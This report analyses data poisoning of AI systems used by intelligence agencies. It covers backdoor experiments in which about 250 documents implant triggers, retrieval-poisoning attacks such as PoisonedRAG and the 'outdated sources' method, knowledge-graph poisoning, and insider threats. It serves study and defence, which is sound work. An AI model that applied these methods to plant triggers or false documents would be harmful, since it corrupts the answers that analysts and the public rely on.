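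People who own a website have more control than people who comment on one, because they can send a crawler a different page from the one a human visitor sees. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes site owners who already do this by setting up their servers to forward AI crawlers' requests to Poison Fountain, a service that supplies poisoned pages. Human visitors, who might complain about strange text, never see the poisoned pages.

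### The Pravda network

A state can combine these methods. According to Hershkovitz, the Pravda network's material has reached Wikipedia in several languages. A developer may then scrape it from there for a training set, or a chatbot may find it in a live search.

A chatbot that repeats one of the network's stories or cites one of its sites has not necessarily been trained on poisoned data. It may have found the page through a web search, especially on a subject that few other pages cover. Researchers call such gaps data voids. If a rumour concerns a small town and no newspaper has covered it, the network's page may be the best match for the question.

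If data voids are the cause, citations should cluster on obscure subjects and become less common once reputable outlets cover those subjects. If the network has managed to corrupt models, its claims should also appear on subjects with plenty of good sources, and should persist when the chatbot's web search is off. An audit's results therefore depend heavily on its questions. Auditors who ask only about stories the network invented will probably find a high rate of repetition, since few other sites discuss them. The rate will probably be lower if they ask ordinary questions about the news. Auditors also need to count answers that cite a story to debunk it separately from answers that repeat it as true.

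The data-void explanation is only mildly reassuring for an analyst. Intelligence questions are often about obscure places and recent events, where good sources are scarcest. A foreign intelligence service that deliberately fills a void, expecting AI systems to search there, is still poisoning those systems.

### Supplying data, labels or models

An agency has already agreed to take its suppliers' products, so an attacker who works through a supplier does not have to rely on a web crawler to collect the poisoned data. The attacker could set up a supplier, bribe an employee of an existing one or break into its network.

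A ship's crew can corrupt ship-tracking data just by broadcasting a false position, which then reaches every company that resells the signals. But the crew cannot alter satellite images of the same stretch of sea, and an analyst who compares the images with the broadcast position may notice that the ship is somewhere else.

A labeller controls the answer the model learns, which most web attackers do not. Hershkovitz includes labelling among the places where insiders can do damage. The labeller normally sees only the pictures assigned to them, and someone may check the work. Suppose a contractor re-examines a random 5 percent of labels and a bribed labeller has changed 40. The chance that the check misses all 40 is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13 percent, so it will probably include at least one. But where one label in twenty is wrong by accident, a single warship labelled as a tanker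 looks like an ordinary mistake, and the checker may well correct it and move on. Looking for a pattern in each labeller's mistakes would be more useful than counting them.

Developers often download a trained model from a public collection, called a model hub, and fine-tune it for their own purpose. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) points out that using a model somebody else trained on poisoned data has the same effect as training on that data oneself. Attackers can poison some models in ways that further training cannot remove. The paper also describes impostors who use a trusted developer's name or credentials to change datasets in a repository.

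The supplier of a poisoned model cannot control which examples the agency adds in fine-tuning or what its analysts will ask. The agency can test the model before using it, but the test can detect the poisoning only if it includes the case the attacker cares about. NSA advises customers to demand a certificate that the model's training data contained no known compromised material. The certificate is useful mainly because it makes somebody responsible, but it covers only what the developer knows, and NSA calls filtering web-scale training data a best-effort endeavour.

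### Write access to an unclassified network

An intruder who can write to an agency's own document store avoids most of the uncertainty, because they don't have to wait for a crawler or get past a quality filter. They could change a date in a saved news story, delete the report that contradicts it, or attach a trusted source's name to a forgery. If a retrieval system searches the store, the change can affect its answers as soon as the index updates.

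An intruder who alters a stored copy usually cannot change the original, so an analyst who follows a news story's link to the newspaper's website might spot the difference. The only other copy of a purchased file may be the vendor's, and few analysts would ask to see it. Administrators reviewing their records might also notice an odd login or a burst of edits.

Systems for open-source intelligence, which draws on public or commercially sold material, are hard to isolate from the internet. WSOC-TV (2026), citing the Washington Post, reported that US classified systems generally have no internet connection, but that analysts who collect public material need access to outside websites.

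### The November 2026 breach

The breach that the New York Times reported on November 24, 2026 involved a system of this type. Volz and colleagues wrote that the breach affected the CIA and at least two other agencies, which two of their sources identified as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and NGA. It happened several weeks before it became public, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media*.

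Nobody has explained publicly how the intruders got in, what they saw or how long they stayed. An ODNI official said there had been "no disruptions to critical capabilities or classified systems". The CIA declined to comment. People familiar with the matter told reporters that no classified material was at risk, and one said the agencies had resolved the problem.

Volz and colleagues reported that the hackers were believed to have used Artex, an AI hacking program that a Chinese engineer released in July. Two of their sources said that this and other early signs pointed to China, although investigators did not know who was responsible. The use of Artex alone is weak evidence of Chinese involvement. The program was free to download, and copies kept circulating after its developer withdrew it in October, according to TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak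 unclassified data*. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels open to the internet.

In early December the New York Times reported that China-linked hackers were likely behind the break-in at the spy agencies' system, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*. The US government has not officially blamed anyone. Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* adds that Microsoft had seen a China-aligned group use Artex against hundreds of organisations, but this does not establish that the same group broke into the agencies' system. China's embassy in Washington denied the accusation, calling it "politically motivated disinformation".

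The breach matters for data poisoning mainly if the intruders altered data rather than only reading it. Volz and colleagues wrote that the breach "exposed" information, but that it was unclear what information. IBTimes UK noted that officials had not disclosed whether the hackers copied anything. TechRadar, crediting the New York Times, said that they took data, which goes beyond what Volz and colleagues reported. There is no mention in these accounts of anyone adding, changing or deleting data.

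They also do not report any official assurance that the data is intact. ODNI's statement about disruptions concerns whether systems kept running, and a document store would keep running with a few false entries in it. It is also not public whether the intruders had write access. According to Gulf News, the FBI had warned on November 13 that attackers using Artex sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours. Privileged accounts can often write as well as read, but there is no public evidence that the intruders obtained one. The incident shows that outsiders can get into a system like this, but it is not a known case of poisoning. Stealing data would be reason enough for a foreign service to try to break in.

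An attacker who can read an agency's data but not change it can still use it to prepare a poisoning attack. Records of analysts' searches would remove much of the guesswork from planting a document for a retrieval system to find. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress made a related point, repeated by IBTimes UK, that access to such searches could reveal an agency's priorities and blind spots. If the records showed that analysts kept looking for news of a minor port and found little, a spy could publish false news about it. The spy would need only a website to do this, and closing the original breach would not prevent it.

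Stolen business records could also help an attacker, who could use a list of an agency's suppliers to choose which companies to infiltrate. An earlier breach hit a contracting website of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. According to SC Media's *US intelligence site breached*, the breach affected companies' proprietary information and details of a CIA technology programme.

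### Crossing into classified systems

If a classified network has no internet connection, a person or program has to copy unclassified files onto it before public data can be combined with the secret reports there. Any false statements in those files are copied too.

In one possible attack, an intruder changes a port's arrival record on an unclassified system so that a tanker seems to have docked on a night when it was at sea. A routine transfer copies the record to a classified store, where software indexes it. When an analyst asks where the tanker was that night, the retrieval system passes the record to a language model along with two secret reports. The model answers that the ship was in port, even though the intruder never entered the classified network.

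Security checks during the transfer can look for malicious software or forbidden file types, but they may not catch a false arrival time. A digital signature could show that the file had not changed since somebody signed it, but this helps only if they signed it before Monday.

Copying the false record onto the classified network can also make it harder to correct. NSA recommends that an AI system's output generally carry the same classification as its input data. An answer based partly on secret reports would then be secret, even if the crucial sentence came from a public record. That protects the secret reports, but a port official or local journalist who could have pointed out the mistake will never see the answer. If administrators later repair the unclassified store, the classified copy stays wrong until somebody corrects that too.

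Transfers may be selective, so the attacker's record might never reach the analyst's system. If it does, the attacker cannot see which questions retrieve it or whether the analyst believes it, so they cannot adjust a version that fails. These limits favor a simple, plausible falsehood over an elaborate scheme.

A commercial language model can carry false material across the same boundary, though much more slowly, if its developer trained it on a poisoned page. Searching the classified store won't find the false material, because no file containing it crosses over.

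It is not publicly known whether the system breached in November supplied data to any classified network. Volz and colleagues note only that spy agencies can use open-source data alongside other intelligence when they form judgments. If the breached system did supply classified networks, the assurance that classified systems were unaffected would mean that the intruders did not enter them, but it would not rule out false data having reached them.

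### Insiders and intruders on classified networks

An employee or contractor with the right account can change data that no outsider can touch, including intercepted calls, agents' reports and the training sets an agency builds for itself. Insiders may also know the clean data (D in the formula for poisoning a training set) and the training method, which outside attackers have to guess. They may even be able to test their false items on the real model.

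How much an insider can do depends on their job. An analyst can usually file new reports but not rewrite other people's. An engineer who prepares training sets may be able to relabel thousands of pictures with one command. An administrator can sometimes also edit the activity records to hide the change. Connecting data stores, as the Pentagon is trying to do, tends to give each account access to more data unless permissions stay narrow.

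An insider may not need special permissions to poison the data. Filing a false report through the normal channel counts as data poisoning if the purpose is to have an AI system retrieve it later. Intelligence services have always had to worry about false reports from their own people, but a retrieval system can show an old report to analysts who know nothing about its author, whereas a colleague who knew the author might have had doubts.

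The NSA tells organisations to protect data from the moment they take it in, against insiders as well as hackers. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* reviews established methods for assessing threats to AI systems. It finds that their closest thing to a safeguard against poisoned datasets is monitoring for drift, and that standard procedures do not cover insiders. Drift monitoring is a poor substitute because someone who works with the data every day can easily make changes slowly.

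A foreign intruder could in principle obtain the same powers by stealing an insider's credentials, but would first have to get onto a network that has no internet connection. That might require recruiting an employee or tampering with equipment that the agency then installs. The intruder would then have to imitate the account holder's normal work, while a real insider can make the false entry during an ordinary shift. The insider's main disadvantage is that the system records their name, so the chance of catching them depends largely on whether they can alter those records.

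## How much false training data changes a model

How much false data an attacker must add to a training set depends largely on the attacker's aim. Making a model worse overall takes a substantial share of the data, while planting a backdoor can take only a few hundred documents, even in a very large training set.

### Moving a cut-off

A simple, hypothetical ship classifier gives each ship a score for military features, such as gun mounts. In its training set, civilian ships average 2 and military ships average 8. The classifier puts its cut-off halfway between them, at 5, and labels every ship above it "military". An attacker who wants untargeted degradation adds false civilian records, each with a score of 10, until they make up a fifth of the civilian data. The civilian average rises to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6, and the cut-off moves to (3.6 + 8) / 2 = 5.8. The classifier now misses military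 ships that score between 5 and 5.8.

If ε (epsilon) stands for the false share of the civilian data, then

civilian average = 2(1 − ε) + 10ε = 2 + 8ε

cut-off = (2 + 8ε + 8) / 2 = 5 + 4ε

This formula depends only on the share of records that are false. If there are 100 genuine civilian ships on file, the attacker needs 25 false records to bring that share to a fifth. With a million genuine ships, the same 25 records would move the cut-off by 0.0001, and the attacker would need 250,000 to reach a fifth.

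The harm from the shift depends on how widely the scores vary. Suppose that both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, and that the two groups are equally common. The clean classifier then gets 2.3 percent of ships wrong. The error rate rises to 2.7 percent when a tenth of the civilian data is false, and to 3.8 percent when a fifth is false. Overall accuracy barely changes, but with a fifth false, the share of military ships that the classifier misses triples, from 2.3 to 7.1 percent, while false alarms become rarer.

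Halving the false share in this example cuts the added error to about a quarter, because 5 was the best possible cut-off and a small shift from the best setting adds very little error. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove a general version in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*: if the training error varies smoothly with ε and the clean model is at a true optimum, a small amount of poison shifts the parameters in proportion to ε and raises the error in proportion to ε².

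Language models turned out to behave differently. For each level of random poison, Halder and colleagues trained a poisoned model and a clean one with the same design, amount of text and training schedule. They then compared the two on clean text, using perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a are numbers fitted to the results. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and with the length of training. Still, the damage shrank as the share of poison shrank. That is bad news for anyone hoping to spoil a web-scale model, since even 1 percent of a training set of 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) is 2.6 billion tokens of false text.

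### 250 documents

Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned data needed for a backdoor as a share of the training data too. Zhang and colleagues, for example, showed in 2024 that an attacker who controls 0.1 percent of a language model's training data can plant several kinds of backdoor. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether the amount needed grows with the training set. They concluded in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that a bigger training set requires hardly any more poisoned samples.

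They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power, so the training sets grew with the models. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

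The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers ran 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably broken. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. It succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

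| Parameters | Tokens in the training set | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. This model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text did not protect it.

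Gibberish is a crude effect, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training an existing model, Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the share of poison from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model trained on. The model picked up the backdoor after about the same amount of poison whether they introduced it a quarter of the way through the original training, halfway through or almost at the end. On eight standard tests, a poisoned version scored within one percentage point of the clean one.

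Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model gives the wrong output the attacker intended. One model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that lacked it.

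They also put the German backdoor into OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 percent, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5 to 9 percent of the smallest set and less than 0.1 percent of the largest. According to the curve they fitted to these results, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples when the clean data increases a hundredfold, though they caution that other formulas could fit as well.

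The number of false examples needed to change a model depends on how the developer trains it. With 1,000 training examples, the number fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers made each adjustment of the parameters 16 times larger.

### Why the count matters more than the share

The ship classifier has a single cut-off, and every record in the training set affects where it falls, so a genuine record can offset a false one. A large network has billions of parameters and, as Zhao and colleagues note, can memorise a few odd examples without getting noticeably worse at ordinary ones.

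Clean data also does little to counteract a backdoor. A million accurate articles about shipping can't teach a model what should follow a trigger phrase that appears in none of them. Training on them keeps the model good at writing about ships, which the attacker wants anyway.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the dilution. They also found that when many poisoned examples were packed into the same training step, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They tentatively suggest that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of separate parameter updates. If so, an attacker who scatters documents across the web is using them efficiently, even without intending to.

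### How far the result reaches

Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for the models that agencies use now. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the largest model Souly and colleagues tested was much smaller than the leading ones. If the count held for a training set of 10 trillion tokens, about one token in 24 million would be poisoned. But that extrapolates across a nearly fortyfold increase in data, and the experiments covered a range of only about twentyfold between the smallest and largest models.

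The behaviours were also simple. Producing gibberish requires no knowledge or judgment, and switching to German requires only a skill the model already has. A foreign intelligence service would more likely want a model to write sensibly but play down evidence of smuggling whenever a certain shipowner comes up. Souly and colleagues do not know whether more complicated behaviour takes more examples, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* expresses the same reservation about backdoors that steal data. For intelligence work, this seems to be the most important gap in the evidence.

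It is also uncertain whether the effects of poisoning survive later training. After the first round of training, developers normally train a model further to answer questions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues imitated this stage by training their poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 percent, and similar training cut it almost to zero in Pythia. But these examples corrected the exact misbehaviour the researchers had planted, and a developer who didn't know about a backdoor would find the right correction only by luck.

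Earlier findings conflict on how well backdoors last. Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that made a model produce gibberish survived later training, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but they inserted theirs after the first round of training.

Graf and colleagues (2026) build on the 250 figure. They think automated commenting could reach that number, even if it means posting on as many as 1 million pages.

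### False facts without a trigger

An attacker may want a model to repeat a falsehood to everyone who asks about a subject. The best-known test of this is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a Nature Medicine paper for which Alber and colleagues put AI-written medical misinformation into The Pile, a widely used collection of training text. They generated 150,000 false articles within 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. In one experiment, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8 percent.

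The poisoned models did as well as before on common language benchmarks, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team did the research, adds that the most popular open-source benchmarks for medical models also failed to identify the poisoned ones. This is probably because a benchmark averages results over many subjects, so errors about one subject barely change the score. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores cannot be the main evidence that a medical model is safe, and recommends testing specifically for misinformation. An intelligence agency would have the same problem if its model did well on general knowledge tests but was wrong about a particular port.

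The vaccine experiment used about eight times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, but had a much weaker effect. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things. A plausible reason for the gap is that training text contains many accurate statements about vaccines, which counteract the false ones, while no clean documents counteract a secret trigger.

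If that is right, the false share of the text on a particular subject should matter more for false facts than the raw count of false articles or their share of the whole training set. Suppose a training set contains 20,000 sound articles about a vaccine and 20 about a minor naval base. Adding 2,000 false articles about the vaccine would make 9 percent of its coverage false, while adding only 20 about the naval base would make half of its coverage false. Alber and colleagues' results are compatible with this, but a proper test would plant the same number of falsehoods about well-covered and obscure subjects and compare the results.

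### Images and radio signals

Agencies also depend on classifiers for images and signals. Two recent experiments give a rough idea of what it takes to plant a backdoor in one, although neither used satellite or radar images.

*CIS-BA* (2025) attacked software that finds objects in ordinary video. Its triggers were arrangements of everyday things, such as a person under a raised umbrella. The attack success rate rose with the share of poisoned examples and levelled off once it passed 0.9 percent of the data. Normal detection stayed stable throughout.

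*Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) concerns software that works out how a radio signal encodes its information, which can help to identify the transmitter. In simulations, poisoning 5 percent of the training set made the backdoor attack succeed about 95 percent of the time, and the software kept its accuracy on clean signals. The success rate stayed above 92 percent even when the noise was about six times as strong as the signal.

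These figures are hard to compare with the 250 documents because they are shares of the training set, not counts. In a training set of 10,000 pictures, 0.9 percent is 90 pictures, which one labeller could mislabel in a morning. In a set of a million, it is 9,000. If the count is what matters for images too, an attacker might need far fewer than 9,000. The experiment by Carlini and colleagues on LAION-400M suggests this, since the 1,000 images they replaced were only 0.00025 percent of the set. But that was targeted poisoning of a single picture, and it did not create a trigger that works on any picture.

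Overhead images can also make a backdoor's trigger hard to detect. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres, a painted symbol 3 metres wide is only 10 pixels across, and cloud, glare or a low viewing angle can blur it. The radio results show that a backdoor can work despite noise, but not how reliably a satellite classifier would respond to a mark on a ship's deck.

### Small training sets

A government training set for a specialised task may contain a few thousand reports, or a few dozen pictures of a rare class of frigate. The results on backdoors suggest that an attacker does not need far fewer poisoned examples just because the set is small. Putting a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples whether the set was small or large. Small sets are more exposed to poisoning mainly for other reasons.

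For false facts and general accuracy, there is less clean data to counteract the poison. Halder and colleagues analyse this in a simplified model in which each training example affects only one of many separate quantities to be learned. When clean examples are plentiful, every quantity receives some poison, but the clean examples far outnumber the false ones. When each quantity has only a handful of clean examples, most receive no poison, but a single false example can dominate the quantity it affects. Lowering the share of poison then reduces the number of quantities affected, but not how badly each one is distorted.

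In one version of the model, cutting the share of poison by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of 100 if clean data is plentiful, but only by a factor of 10 if it is scarce. When the data is extremely uneven, the comparison reverses. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that a related mechanism explains the fractional exponent they found in language models. Six false pictures of the frigate matter a great deal if a classifier has only 12 genuine ones.

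Fewer people also work on a small dataset, so one bribed labeller or compromised contractor may handle a large part of it. Fine-tuning on specialised data is often a model's last training. In the Llama experiments, poison at the start of fine-tuning mostly failed because the clean examples that followed gradually removed its effect. Poison at the end worked well if there were at least 100 examples and the parameter adjustments had not yet become too small. A model that goes into service straight after a short round of fine-tuning gets little clean training to remove the effect of any poison.

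Testing is harder as well, because an agency with 12 pictures of a frigate can spare only a few of them for tests.

Small training sets have the advantage that people can read them in full. At five minutes per report, one person could read 3,000 reports in 250 hours. The reader would still have to recognise the false ones, which would be easy for an English question with a German answer and much harder for a false arrival date. Poisoning experiments do not always include this kind of check. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, leaves to future work whether attacks succeed as well against a defender who validates the data before training.

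A web-scale training set is far too big for people to read, and anyone with a website can try to add text to it. Whether a smaller government set is easier to poison therefore depends on the attacker. Someone with no access to the agency or its contractors has better odds on the open web, while an insider can probably do more with the government set.

### Can clean data outnumber the poison?

In its 2025 guidance, NSA advises developers to add more clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. NSA says this works only during training and only if the poisoned examples are few.

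The advice is sound for untargeted degradation. In the ship example, adding 25 false records to 100 genuine ones moved the cut-off from 5 to 5.8. If the agency adds 400 more genuine records of civilian ships, the false share drops from 20 percent to less than 5, and the cut-off falls to 5.19.

Augmentation, which NSA describes as a way to get more data, uses software to make slightly altered copies of existing examples. It does not reduce the share of false data, because the software copies false examples along with genuine ones. If it turns each of the 125 civilian records into four, the set will contain 400 genuine records and 100 false ones, so a fifth will still be false. In a backdoor attack, augmentation might even help the attacker by multiplying the examples that contain the trigger.

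The experiments of Souly and colleagues are strong evidence against relying on extra clean data to stop backdoors. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold made almost no difference in fine-tuning, and increasing it more than twentyfold made no visible difference in training from scratch. Extra clean data did not stop the backdoor even with only 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens, which meets NSA's condition that the poisoned examples be few.

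Clean data seems to weaken a backdoor more when it comes after the poison than when the two are mixed. In the Llama experiments, when all the poison came first, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after about 100,000 clean examples. In Pythia, continued clean training weakened the German backdoor only slowly, and the speed varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poison, for reasons they could not explain. An agency that buys a model could therefore reduce the risk somewhat by fine-tuning it on data it trusts. But it would struggle to tell whether this had worked, because the researchers measured the decline by using the trigger, which the agency does not have. Detectors and special training methods are meant to work without the trigger.

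Whether extra data corrects a false fact probably depends more on the data's subject than on its quantity. Another billion words of general text would do little to correct a false story about a minor port, but 50 accurate reports on the port might do a lot. Such reports are scarce on the open web, which made the port a good target. The agency may have some in its classified files, but it can do only limited training on secret data.

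Collecting more data can also bring in more poison. Souly and colleagues point out that a larger training set gives attackers more places to plant documents, while the number they need stays about the same. Suppose one web page in a million carries a particular backdoor. A developer who collects 50 million pages gets 50 poisoned ones, probably too few to have any effect. A developer who collects five times as many pages gets 250.

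## False documents in systems that search before answering

A false document in a retrieval system works faster than poisoned training data because it can affect answers as soon as the software indexes it, with no model training required. The attacker does not need to know which language model will read the document, and replacing the model does not remove the document. When Maven's users moved from Claude to ChatGPT and Grok, any false documents in Maven's stores would have remained available to the new models.

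### Two conditions for success

When an analyst asks a question q, the software gives every passage T in the store a similarity score S(q, T) and passes the k highest-scoring passages to the model. In published experiments k is usually 5 or 10. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, the study that started this line of research, derived two conditions that a false document P has to meet:

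- retrieval condition: S(q, P) is among the k highest scores in the store
- generation condition: the model gives the attacker's answer when it reads P

The chance of success is therefore

P(success) = P(P is retrieved) × P(model gives the false answer, if P is retrieved)

False texts must meet both conditions to succeed reliably. In one experiment, texts that closely matched the question but asserted nothing false came up in every search, but produced the attacker's answer only 3 percent of the time. False statements not adapted to the search made up about half of the retrieved texts and succeeded 69 percent of the time. Texts designed to meet both conditions succeeded 97 percent of the time.

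The size of the document store has little effect on whether the system retrieves a false passage about the tanker, because only other passages about the tanker can outrank it. Ten million articles on football and cookery do not lower its rank.

### How many of the five are false

Zou and colleagues tested whether a model gives the answer supported by most of the passages it reads. Using 100 factual questions, they varied how many of the five passages given to the model were false. If the model followed the majority, it would give the false answer whenever three or more passages were false, but never when only one or two were.

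| False passages among the five | What a majority vote would choose | False answers measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The truth | 48% |
| 2 | The truth | 76% |
| 3 | The falsehood | 84% |
| 4 | The falsehood | 90% |
| 5 | The falsehood | 100% |

The model clearly did not choose its answer by majority vote among the passages. This is probably partly because some of the genuine passages did not contain the answer, since the system got only 70 percent of these questions right even without an attack. One passage that places the tanker in port on Tuesday can easily outweigh four about its age, owner, flag and cargo.

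Multiplying these rates by the chances of retrieval gives the attack's overall success rate. Suppose an attacker plants two documents, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of reaching the top five. Both reach it 36 percent of the time and exactly one does 48 percent of the time, so the attack succeeds in 0.36 × 0.76 + 0.48 × 0.48, or about 50 percent of cases. If rewriting the documents to match the question better raises each one's chance to 90 percent, the attack succeeds in about 70 percent of cases.

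### From five documents to one

In their main experiment, Zou and colleagues inserted five false texts per targeted question into a store of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. They assumed the attacker could not read the store or query the model. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97 percent of the targeted questions. The rate was 99 percent in a store of 5.2 million passages and 91 percent in one of 8.8 million. The false texts turned up in searches for only 0.3 percent of 1,000 unrelated questions and changed none of the answers, so a general test would almost certainly miss them.

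With five false texts and k set to 5, every text the system retrieved could be false. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that such attacks work only when the false texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. The table above neither confirms nor refutes this. Attacks with two false passages out of five succeeded 76 percent of the time, but the other three passages may not all have contained the correct answer.

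The same paper introduced an attack that needs only one document per question. The document gives a false answer and presents the correct one as outdated, to make the model discount the genuine passages. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) reports that two versions of the attack succeeded 95 and 97 percent of the time in the original tests. In Korn's own test, on 2.7 million passages, the attack succeeded 83 percent of the time. Most of the difference arises because Korn did not count an attack as successful if the answer mentioned the falsehood but still reached the truth.

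In a newer attack, the attacker plants a single document claiming that recent events have overturned the accepted answer and citing several invented authorities who endorse the new one. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 61 to 91 percent for this attack, compared with 22 to 46 percent for the original PoisonedRAG method when it was limited to one document per question. But the document stores were tiny, with between 115 and 9,139 genuine passages. In the smallest, the 100 false documents (one for each test question) made up nearly half of the store. The success rate was lowest, at 61 to 63 percent, in the largest store, and Lu and colleagues warn against reading the results as measurements on full collections.

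### Many questions at once

An attacker who has to write a separate document for every question needs to know the questions. In *UniC-RAG*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted questions into groups with similar meanings and designed one text for each group, intended to appear in the search results for any question in it. By adding 100 texts to collections of millions, they attacked between 500 and 2,000 questions at once and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. The attacker in this experiment knew the inner workings of the search software, which is realistic where an agency uses a publicly available search model.

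The texts in this experiment made the model refuse to answer, give out a harmful link or issue a harmful computer command. They did not plant a different false fact for each question, which would be much harder to do with one text. For an intelligence agency, the closest equivalent is untargeted degradation, in which analysts get so many refusals that they stop using the tool, though someone would notice this fairly quickly.

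### False threat reports and knowledge graphs

Some systems search a knowledge graph instead of a collection of documents. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as one between a company and a tanker it owns. Software often builds the graph automatically from written reports, so a false report can become a false link that no longer looks like a report.

In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Priyanka Ranade and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write false cyber-threat reports. Such reports describe hackers' methods and the software flaws they exploit. Cybersecurity professionals were about as likely to accept the false reports as the true ones. When the researchers added false reports to a cybersecurity knowledge graph, it returned wrong answers to queries. Current models write far better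 than GPT-2, so specialists who judge a report by how it reads would probably be no better at spotting false ones today.

More recently, *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage to graphs, though these held general knowledge instead of threat reports. The researchers added at most 20 false links per question to graphs of about 4,200 links and ran 1,628 questions through four systems. In the worst-hit system, the share of questions with exactly the right set of answers fell from 45.8 to 8.9 percent. The same number of randomly chosen links lowered it only to 40.9 percent, so most of the damage came from where the attacker placed the links. The system still included at least one correct answer for 76 percent of questions, down from 86, which suggests that the attack mostly mixed wrong answers in with the right ones. An analyst who asked who owns a tanker might therefore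 get a false name alongside the real owner's.

The attack affected the other three systems less. The one that was most accurate under attack fell from 44.3 to 34.5 percent on the exact-match measure. It used one model to propose answers and a separate, general-purpose model to choose among them, which the researchers think helped.

| Study | Size of the store | False items inserted | Success rate |
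|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 2.7 to 8.8 million passages | 5 per question | 91 to 99% |
| Korn, standard design | 2.7 million passages | 1 per question | 83% |
| Lu and colleagues | 115 to 9,139 passages | 1 per question | 61 to 91% |
| Geng and colleagues | Millions of passages | 100 for 500 to 2,000 questions | Over 90% |
| Zhao and colleagues, knowledge graphs | About 4,200 links per question | Up to 20 links per question | 14 to 43% |

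For the knowledge graphs, an attack counted as successful if the system's top answer was one of the attacker's. The success rates are not strictly comparable because the studies used different models, questions and ways of counting.

### Which system designs resist

Nearly all of these attacks on document stores targeted the simplest design, which searches once and then answers. In May 2026, Korn compared that design with three others on 921 questions, with one false document per question. All four used the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

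In the agentic design, the model chooses what to search for and can search again. In the debate design, ten copies of the model each read one passage and debate the answer, and then another copy writes the conclusion. The recursive design collects every passage from every relevant article, typically about 2,600 passages, and the model writes small programs to sort and compare them.

Korn tried two kinds of false document. Plain ones stated the wrong answer in ordinary prose, as an honestly mistaken author might. Crafted ones used the "outdated sources" technique and matched the question more closely.

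| Design | Correct with no false document | Fooled by a plain false document | Fooled by a crafted one | Median time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% | 6.4 seconds |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% | 11.0 seconds |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% | Not given here |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% | 79.5 seconds |

The "fooled" columns cover only questions that the design answered correctly without an attack, and in which the search found the false document.

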